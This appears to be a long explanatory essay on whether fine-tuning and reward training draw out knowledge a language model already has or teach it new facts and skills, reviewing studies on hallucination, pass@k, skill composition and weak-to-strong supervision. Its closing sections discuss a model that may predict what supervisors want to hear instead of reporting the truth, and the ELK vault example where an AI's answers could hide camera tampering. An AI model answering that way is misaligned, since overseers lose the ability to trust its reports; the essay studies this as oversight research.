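They fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on 6,142 facts from a single class, and tested them all on the same new questions. The table shows accuracy with training stopped at the best point, as judged on a separate set of questions.

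| Class of test question | Share of the test | Tuned on highly known facts | Tuned on maybe known facts | Tuned on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 23.5% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Maybe known | 25.8% | 60.1% | 69.9% | 52.9% |
| Weakly known | 17.7% | 9.0% | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Unknown | 33.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All | 100% | 40.5% | 43.6% | 37.5% |

The first column of results is an easy-to-hard test, where "easy" means easy for this model. After training on thousands of easy facts, the model answered nearly every other easy question, but it barely improved on facts it had never produced. A copy that correctly answered every question outside the unknown class would have scored 67%. The best copy scored 43.6%, so tuning also failed to draw out many facts that the model could sometimes recall.

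The last column is more surprising, because training on answers the model had never produced worked nearly as well as training on facts it knew. Hase and colleagues' hard StrategyQA examples may have failed because the model couldn't tell that their answers were true, but elicitation can't always require the model to recognize that the training answers are true. For facts the model knows well, showing it what kind of answer to give seems to be enough, as the format reading predicts.

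Training on maybe known facts gave 69.9% accuracy on similar test questions, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Format doesn't explain the difference, because all the training sets had the same format, and none of them contained the test facts. Neither elicitation reading predicts the difference in its simple form, since the highly known examples were just as true. Perhaps a model learns little about using shaky knowledge from questions it always gets right. Whatever the reason, the result weakens an argument for teaching, because it shows that harder examples can help with harder questions without supplying any of the missing facts.

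### How fast the model learned new facts

In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on equal parts known and unknown facts. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data. By then the model had learned to answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, which it learned much later. Some of this difference is expected, because a model that already gives the right answer has less to change. But the result also suggests that Hase and colleagues' fine-tuning was much too brief to add many facts, since it used only about 12 updates, while five passes in this experiment took about 240.

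As the model learned the unknown facts, it got worse at questions it could previously answer. The researchers call these new errors hallucinations. They fitted a simple equation to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. In an evenly mixed training set, learning all the known facts and none of the unknown ones gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.6%. Learning the unknown facts too lowers it to 36.4%. The researchers found smaller effects in the same direction on kinds of question that weren't in the training data.

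Removing the unknown facts or replacing their answers with "I don't know" avoided most of the harm. The replacement made the model decline about 41% of the test questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8%, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything. Correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, but wrong answers fell further, from 57% to 22%.

### What has followed since 2024

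Later studies have confirmed the harm in other models and changed the explanation for it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that training on unknown facts raised the risk of hallucination on the same task and on others. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that five Llama models did up to 14% worse on factual questions when tuned on 1,920 examples than when tuned on 240.

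Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Their main model, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the question format in one or two passes. At that point it correctly answered 93% of the highly known questions kept out of training. This figure fell by about 15 points as the model went on to learn the unknown facts, but it didn't fall when they trained only on known facts.

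They then let only some of the weights change. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each word.

| Weights that could change | Known facts in training | Unknown facts in training | Known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
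| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |

The attention-only copy learned to answer questions while learning almost no new facts. Elicitation therefore doesn't depend on the changes that store facts, even though ordinary fine-tuning can elicit knowledge and store new facts at the same time.

Gekhman and colleagues thought in 2024 that training a model on facts it doesn't know gets it into the habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with two sets of invented places. One set had names like "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other had random codes for names. The model learned the country of every place in both sets, even with a million places. Training on a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on codes never lowered it by more than 4. Both sets gave the model the same practice at answering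 about unfamiliar places, so a bad habit can't be the main cause of the drop. The new facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar names.

The harm is also largely avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, it learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

### Medical codes with and without a latent trace

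The unknown class may contain both facts that a model stores weakly and facts it doesn't store at all. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tried to separate the two using the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalog of medical signs and symptoms that gives each term a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The codes are arbitrary, so a model can't derive them by reasoning.

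Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right code for only 22 of 800 terms. The researchers also sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of it if at least one was correct. The reported averages imply that only about 7% or 8% of the terms met this standard. They then trained an adapter on all 800 codes for 20 passes, with five wordings of each question per pass.

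| | With latent knowledge | Without latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a code | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Fastest learning in a single pass | 21.1% of codes, in pass 2 | 9.7% of codes, in pass 4 |
| Learned within 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The model also learned faster when the trace was stronger. If at least a tenth of the samples were correct, it learned the code in an average of 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for weaker traces.

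Other things could make a code easier to learn, including how common it is in medical papers and how many diseases the catalog links to the term. After adjusting for these, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that the model learned codes with a latent trace about 2.7 times as fast as codes without one, and they call latent knowledge the strongest predictor. That ranking depends on the units, because they measured the number of linked diseases in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation multiplied the speed by 2.4, so two would multiply it by about 5.8 (2.4²), more than a latent trace does.

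The 69.7% in the table shows that fine-tuning can teach a model new facts. These codes took about 57 repetitions each on average, compared with about 15 for codes with a trace. Some of the codes without a detected trace may have had one too weak to appear in 50 samples.

The model did much worse on codes that weren't in the training data. In a second experiment, the researchers trained it on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalog of what genes do, and tested it on another 400. It initially got 379 of the test codes wrong, and it answered only 22 of those correctly at any point during training. Most of the 22 were among the 40 or so codes for which the model had latent knowledge. Learning hundreds of training codes led to almost no improvement on the other 338.

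### Facts a model has but doesn't give

A model can also have a fact that sampling doesn't reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it writes "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores come from a linear probe on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

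In one question, the researchers asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers compared each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The correct answer scored higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the model's probability of writing them, in five when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the probe scored them.

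Gekhman and colleagues tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal measure was on average 40% higher than the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so an increase from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and on 56% of the questions every sample was wrong. When they added the correct answer to these samples, the probe ranked it first on 9% of all questions. Some of these successes may be luck, since a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first. But the model never gave these answers, so the probe hadn't simply learned to prefer what the model tends to say.

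A fact may therefore still be in the model even if Gekhman and colleagues classed it as unknown in 2024 after 170 wrong answers. However, fine-tuning on highly known facts recovered only 0.6% of these unknown facts. If many of them were in the model, easy examples were a poor way to bring them out.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that recall is now a larger problem than missing knowledge in stronger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't reliably answer ordinary questions about a quarter to a third of them. The storage figures may be somewhat high, since a hundred words of context can help a model guess, and facts that aren't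 in Wikipedia may be much less well stored. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, had failed to store 85% of the facts.

Letting a model reason before answering recovers many of the facts it can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues found that, in the models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts but only 5% to 20% of those that didn't seem to be stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that part of the benefit comes from recalling related facts first and part from the extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." still raised its accuracy on one set of factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%.

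### What this means for hard exam questions

Training on easy biology questions can't teach a model a specialist fact, such as which enzyme a rare disorder disables. If the model didn't learn that fact in pretraining, it has to guess, however many easy questions it has trained on. Easy-to-hard generalization on fact questions is therefore limited to what the model learned in pretraining.

The same limit applies to hard training data, unless it happens to contain the facts in the test. A question about one enzyme rarely gives the answer to a question about another. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues found an SGR near 100% on the two knowledge tests, ARC and MMLU, though a model could have an SGR of 100% and still answer most of the questions wrong.

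Training on hard data can even produce a worse model than training on easy data. Gekhman and colleagues trained copies of a model until each had learned its entire training set. The copy trained on unknown facts scored 25.8%, while the one trained on highly known facts scored 40.0%.

Multiple-choice questions make the limit less strict, because the model only has to recognize the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing an answer when a question reversed the order in which the source text gave the fact, but this difficulty disappeared when the question included answer options. Partial knowledge also helps, since a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time.

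Fine-tuning can raise the limit by adding facts, as the medical codes and invented places show, but the training data has to contain those facts. A hospital could teach a model its own drug codes this way. A supervisor who doesn't know the answer to a question can't put it in the training data, and easier questions won't contain it either.

The argument also doesn't apply to questions that a model can answer by combining facts it already has. Suppose it has learned that insulin lowers blood sugar and that a certain drug makes the body release insulin. It can then work out that the drug may cause low blood sugar, even if its pretraining text didn't include that fact. Many hard exam questions require this kind of reasoning as well as stored facts.

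## Rewards on easy problems and new skills

Easy training data is more likely to teach a model reasoning than facts, because a procedure that the model practices on short problems may also work on long ones. Models usually practice through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks their final answers. Nobody has to write solutions, so every response that earns a reward comes from the model. That makes it hard to tell whether rewards teach a new skill or only make the model use its best existing methods more often, as random rewards sometimes did.

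### Judging solutions to harder problems

A program can check an answer only if someone knows the correct one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoided this limit by training a second model to do the checking. They used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. On the easy problems, they trained a generator to write solutions and a reward model to predict whether each step is correct. Both started from Llemma, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics that comes in versions with 7 and 34 billion weights.

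The generator did nearly as well after fine-tuning on easy problems as after fine-tuning on all five levels. On a test covering every level, the 34B version fine-tuned on solutions written by ChatGPT scored 32.2% when trained on easy problems and 35.4% when trained on all levels. With lower-quality solutions from an untuned GPT-4, it scored 24.8% and 25.6%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model learns how to solve the problems only from good solutions, and picks up just the format from poor ones.

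They first used the reward model to choose among finished solutions. The 34B generator scored 46.0% when it wrote 256 solutions to each problem and the most common answer was chosen. It reached 52.5% with 1,024 solutions and votes weighted by the reward model's scores. Weighted voting had a larger advantage over ordinary voting on the hard problems. This is a very pure form of elicitation, because choosing among solutions doesn't change the generator, which must already have written the right answer.

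The same approach worked for programming. When a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs by Code Llama 34B, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. The number of competition problems solved rose from zero to three out of 100.

Sun and colleagues then used rewards to train the 7B generator further.

| Training of the 7B generator | Easy test problems | Hard test problems | All |
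|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Then rewards on easy problems for correct final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Or rewards on all problems, with the reward model's scores | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The final score of 34.0% beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on problems of every level, which Sun and colleagues present as a success for easy supervision. But the test has 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, and the generator solved 23 more easy problems than before and only 3 more hard ones. With the GPT-4 solutions, the gain was about seven hard problems. A different training algorithm, given the hard questions and the reward model's scores, lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%. The reward model evidently worked better for selecting good solutions than for training a model to write them.

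Judging solutions may carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than writing them does, because a long solution consists of short steps. Suppose a hard problem takes 12 steps and a generator gets each one right 85% of the time. It gets the whole solution right only 14% of the time (0.85^12). Each step may be no harder than one in an easy problem, such as expanding a bracket, so a reward model trained on easy problems can still check it. To reject a wrong solution, the reward model has to detect only one mistake. It can also misjudge many solutions and still be useful, as long as correct ones tend to score higher. This advantage should shrink when the difficulty lies in finding the right approach, because a solution can fail even though every step is valid.

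### What many attempts reveal

Whether rewards teach a model anything depends on what it could do before, and a single attempt at each problem is a poor measure of that. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, then for a single problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. One argument is that if a base model solves a problem in repeated attempts, later training can't have supplied the ability to solve it.

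In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models before and after training with rewards. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights on six sets of math problems, from GSM8K to the AIME competition. They also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures.

The trained models did better when they had one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the untrained models overtook them on every set of problems. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the untrained 32B model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

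To see how this crossover can happen, suppose an untrained model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. Training then raises that chance to 90% for 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest.

| Attempts at each problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 50 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it no longer uses the unusual approaches that occasionally solved the other problems. Similarly, in one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

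A model with a lower pass@k may still have learned to solve some new problems, if it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Yue and colleagues checked for this on AIME 2024 and found that the trained model solved almost no problems that the untrained one couldn't. They conclude that rewards make a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than the original at every number of attempts, which suggests that it learned methods it hadn't been able to use before.

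### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can find a correct answer without any correct reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right answer. On a four-option question, ten random guesses have a 94% chance. Pass@k is therefore useless for multiple-choice tests like ARC and MMLU unless someone checks the reasoning.

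Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, looking at the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The untrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one response had correct reasoning. On AIME, the figure was five out of six, after they excluded one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results support the finding. A program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck, and the untrained models overtook the trained ones on programming problems too.

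*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with its most probable response before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Luck is an even less likely explanation here, because an average of 23.5% of single attempts were correct, far more than guessing would produce. But the model could already solve these problems fairly often, so the result is little evidence about problems it solves once in a thousand attempts. The study attributes most of the gain from short training to format, but it also found that longer training modestly improved the reasoning itself.

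### From one in a thousand to nine in ten

A language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so being able to produce a solution can't be enough to count as knowing it. Suppose a base model writes a fully correct chain of reasoning in one attempt out of 1,000, and training raises this to nine out of ten. The fact that the model could already produce the solution isn't enough to call this change elicitation.

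If a problem has ten steps, each with two plausible moves of which only one leads to the answer, a model that picks moves at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 62% chance of writing at least one correct solution, even though it does no better than chance at any step. Learning to solve the problem ordinarily means learning to make those ten choices reliably.

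Another model might know all ten moves but begin with an unsuitable method 999 times out of 1,000. Training would only have to change how the model starts. Both models have almost the same pass@1000, so it can't distinguish elicitation from teaching here.

A better test would give the untrained model a hint about the method or ask it to pick the correct solution from several attempts. If the hint raises its success rate to nearly 90%, or if it can already pick the correct solution, the rewards probably drew out what it already knew. If neither happens, the rewards must have supplied information about which moves work. Yue and colleagues showed that an untrained model assigns high probability to a trained model's responses, but they tested only two problems, and a model can assign high probability to a response without recognizing it as correct.

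Training typically samples about eight responses to each problem. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of the eight is correct only 0.8% of the time, so the model will rarely receive a reward for that problem. If its success rate still rises to 90%, most of the improvement probably came from practice on easier problems. That would be easy-to-hard generalization, and calling it elicitation wouldn't explain what carried over from the easier problems.

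### Problems the model never solves

GRPO compares a model's responses to a problem with one another, so if they are all wrong and get 0, or all right and get 1, the reward for that problem doesn't change the model's weights. The model therefore learns from problems it solves some of the time, and very hard or very easy problems contribute little.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary training with rewards lowered average pass@256 on three sets of competition problems by 0.5 points. They then added worked solutions from a teacher model. In each round, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256, and fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions before returning to rewards.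 After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models.

The improvement shows that a model's limit at 256 attempts isn't fixed, but the teacher's solutions seem to have been essential. It's less clear that they taught the model anything new. With only twenty solutions, the training may have mainly drawn out existing skill, as the thousand examples in *s1* and *LIMO* may have done. Another drawback for supervision is that a person or a stronger model must be able to solve problems at the edge of the trained model's ability.

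Longer training may also get past the limit. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) cite it as evidence that new capabilities may emerge from continued training on challenging problems, although they found none in their own experiments. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), another study of prolonged training, suggests caution in interpreting such gains. Its starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic, partly because of formatting. After training, it was highly accurate on these tasks but often made no meaningful progress on some of the harder puzzles, games and programming tasks.

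### Practicing combinations of skills

The best evidence for teaching comes from invented tasks, where researchers can control what a model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if one function reverses a word and another doubles each letter, applying them in turn to "cat" gives "tac" and then "ttaacc". The researchers first taught the model to predict the output of each function separately, then used rewards to train it on combinations.

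Rewarding the model on problems that combined only two functions taught it to handle pairs it hadn't practiced. It also got better at combining more than two functions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which trains the model to predict the text, produced no such improvement. The ability also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k results look pessimistic because researchers used tasks that the base models already did well on. If a model can solve nearly every problem in a few hundred attempts, training can add little. This is a fair objection to the general claim that training with rewards never teaches models anything new, but it doesn't explain the results on the hardest AIME problems, where the untrained models had plenty of room to improve.

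It is unclear from the string experiments whether the rewards taught the model to combine functions or led it to apply a method it already knew to unfamiliar material. Pretraining can't have included these particular combinations, but it must have included many examples of using one step's result in the next. Transfer to a different task is consistent with both explanations.

The choice of practice problems mattered a great deal. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model only for single functions, it became very good at those but still couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar pattern in mathematics. After practicing two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

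Training on short combinations worked better. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. It then tested models on chains of three.

| Model size (billions of weights) | After rewards on single problems | After rewards on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

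These are large gains on problems longer than any in the training pairs. They don't show whether the models learned new mathematics, since a model could improve just by keeping better track of intermediate answers. But many hard problems require that skill, and practice on pairs evidently improved it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on the other side. They invented a form of arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and totals wrap around after 10. In some problems the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number, and in others to find the starting number from the result. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on worked solutions with two to five steps. The solutions worked forward from the start, backward from the result, or by a mixture of the two. They then gave rewards on either short or long problems and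 tested every version on problems with six to nine steps.

| Method in the worked solutions | Before rewards | Rewards on 2 to 5 steps | Rewards on 6 to 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Rewards on easy problems helped only the model that had seen both methods. It had been choosing between them at random, and it learned from the rewards which one suited each type of problem. This is elicitation, since it had already learned both methods in the earlier fine-tuning. The forward-only model never learned the missing method, and its accuracy at finding the unknown starting number stayed between 9% and 11% whichever problems earned rewards.

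Rewards on long problems raised the backward-only model's accuracy at finding the unknown number from 38.9% to 96.0%, whereas rewards on short problems lowered it to 25.6%. The model could already solve nearly all the short problems of this type, so it could learn very little from rewards on them. The long problems exposed a weakness, which training on them fixed. This looks like teaching, or at least a large improvement in a known method, but it required training on hard problems.

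Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested rewards on chains of three to five problems. The rewards worked well if the worked solutions had included chains of two, and otherwise had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, where knowing the separate functions was enough.

One possible explanation is that the models differed in how often they managed a combination before training. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, show mathematically that rewards can strengthen a useful step only if the model already takes it sometimes. Suppose that 1% of a model's responses carry an intermediate result forward correctly, and that half of these reach the right answer, compared with 5% of the others. About 9% of the rewarded responses then contain the useful step, so training makes it more common. If no response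 contains the step, training can't reward it. Kong and colleagues also ran experiments with string functions like Yuan and colleagues'. When they left a skill out of the rewarded problems, practicing it alone didn't make up for the omission, but practicing combinations that used it did.

A model can build only some skills this way. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined a rotating box with a moving one, up from almost none, although it had never practiced that combination. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different kind of solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a number game in which a model builds an expression that equals a target. Training helped with more numbers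 and with expressions of new shapes, but some shapes remained difficult even when they needed no more steps than others.

A training problem's difficulty matters less than whether it contains the kind of reasoning that hard problems need. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not prepare a model for combinations. Hase and colleagues' easy GSM8K problems had two or three steps, so they included practice in using the result of one step in the next. One-step problems could cover all the same arithmetic and still prepare a model much less well for an eight-step problem.

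## Supervising models on questions humans cannot answer

Easy training data matters most where people can't produce hard training data. Suppose a company uses a model to write very large programs and wants to know whether each is safe to run. Engineers can't check a million lines carefully enough to be sure, but they can reliably label short programs as safe or unsafe.

If easy labels only draw out what a model already knows, they might be enough. A model that can write large programs has probably learned to recognize unsafe code in them, so the engineers only need to get it to report what it knows, rather than teach it what unsafe code looks like. Labels on short programs may do that. If the model then also reports what it knows about large programs, nobody has to label those. Hase and colleagues' results with school-level examples and college-level questions are what we would expect if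 this argument is right.

The argument has three premises:

1. The model already has the knowledge that the hard questions need.
2. Easy labels make the model give true answers, rather than follow another rule that gives the same answers to easy questions.
3. The model keeps giving true answers when the questions go beyond what people can check.

Evidence that easy labels draw out what a model already knows, rather than teach it something new, supports only the first premise, that the model has the knowledge. The model can still use that knowledge to predict what its supervisors want to hear.

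### A weak model as the supervisor

Researchers can't easily test how well people would supervise a model that knows more than any person does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

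They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), as in the probe experiments, but with the supervisor's accuracy as the floor:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

"Student" is the larger model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the larger model only copied the small model, its PGR would be zero.

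| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest supervisor | A confidence loss, which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training on the text of the replies, which added 10 to 20 points |

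The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own answers. For the largest students, the training target eventually gave the supervisor's label a weight of 25% and the student's own answer 75%. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student's answer is "true", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 82.5%. Training can therefore reinforce the student's answer even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. The method adds no new labels, so the rise from 25% to nearly 80% is good evidence that the student already had much of the knowledge it needed.

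With ordinary fine-tuning, students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping training at the best moment gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that a strong model should avoid training too long on weak labels. But finding the best moment required correct labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman model wouldn't have.

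PGR can also make supervision look more useful than it is, because it compares the student with its supervisor instead of with the student's own zero-shot score. In chess, some large models did worse after training with a much weaker supervisor than they had zero-shot.

The results are weakest for predicting human preferences, the task that most resembles how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

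### Whether the model has the knowledge

Burns and colleagues warn that GPT-4's pretraining text very likely contained science questions similar to those in one of their datasets. This would make drawing out a model's knowledge look easier than it will be when that knowledge is superhuman.

Nobody has written down the answers to questions that no human can answer, but a model could still learn some of them by combining facts from different fields, by predicting data such as images or measurements, or by practicing for rewards. Burns and colleagues suspect that this knowledge will be harder to elicit. One possible reason is that a model may store it in terms that don't match any human concept, so even a truthful answer would have to be translated.

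"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested image models that had learned without labels, because a language model's pretraining text may already include human answers to similar questions. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A simple classifier trained on one strong model's activations reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so the weak labels recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on correct labels (the PGR). This shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge from a model that has never seen labels for it. However, the categories were ordinary human ones, so the result is only limited evidence about superhuman knowledge.

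Burns and colleagues also ran a direct easy-to-hard test in chess, using only correct labels. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, recorded as lists of moves. The researchers fine-tuned models on as many as 50,000 easy puzzles, written in the same notation, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000, which are hard for most people. The models improved on average across all puzzles, but on the hard ones they did about as well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse.

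This result is less encouraging than Hase and colleagues', perhaps because the chess models had already learned the notation and so had little to learn about format from the examples. Training on easy puzzles did improve play at and somewhat above the puzzles' own level, which looks more like practice than the release of a general ability to find the best move. If the models had more knowledge of hard positions than their zero-shot moves showed, the easy puzzles did not bring it out.

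Some models can now solve problems that no person has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open mathematical problems in the official test and 5 across all attempts. None of the 68 had a known solution as of August 2026, and a program checked the proofs.

The model can't have memorized these solutions from its pretraining text. It may have combined methods from that text, or used skills it learned later through reinforcement learning. Some experiments with invented tasks suggest that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. If so, pretraining alone doesn't determine what a model knows, and easy labels might draw out knowledge it gained from earlier reinforcement learning.

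However, reward training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A model could become better than any human at proofs without becoming better at judging whether an economic policy is wise. The first premise may therefore be most plausible in the fields where people need it least, because a program can check the model's work.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the supervisor

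Training on easy labels may not get a model to give an answer it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), using an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault and predicts what its camera will show after each possible series of actions. People choose among the predicted videos but can't follow the more complicated actions. A series of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

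The AI must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. The obvious solution is to train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple situations where people are sure of the answer. This relies on easy-to-hard generalization, and Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the approach would work. But they describe two ways the trained system could produce its answers.

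A direct translator converts what the AI represents about the vault into human terms. For example, if the AI tracks what is at each point in space, the translator would check whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A human simulator instead predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
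|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crude drawing over the lens and takes the diamond | The drawing | No | No | No |
| A thief sends the camera a perfect fake image and takes the diamond | The diamond | Not in the training data | No | Yes |

As with the truth and well-informed opinion, the two agree on every training example, so more easy labels can't show the model which one to follow.

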